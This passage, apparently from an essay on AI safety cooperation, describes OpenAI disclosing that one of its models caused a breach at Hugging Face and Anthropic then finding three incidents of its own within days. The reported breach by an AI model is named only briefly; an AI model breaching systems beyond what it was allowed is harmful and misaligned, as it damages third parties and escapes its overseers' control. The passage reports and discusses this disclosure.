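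Some laboratories already describe safety as a shared problem. Anthropic favours a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. Hugging Face's chief executive said after the breach that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, and what happened next is better evidence. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, Anthropic started searching its own records on July 23, and by the following day it had found all three incidents it reported that month. OpenAI's warning had exposed a competitor's problem in three days, and neither company had to give up any advantage over the other.
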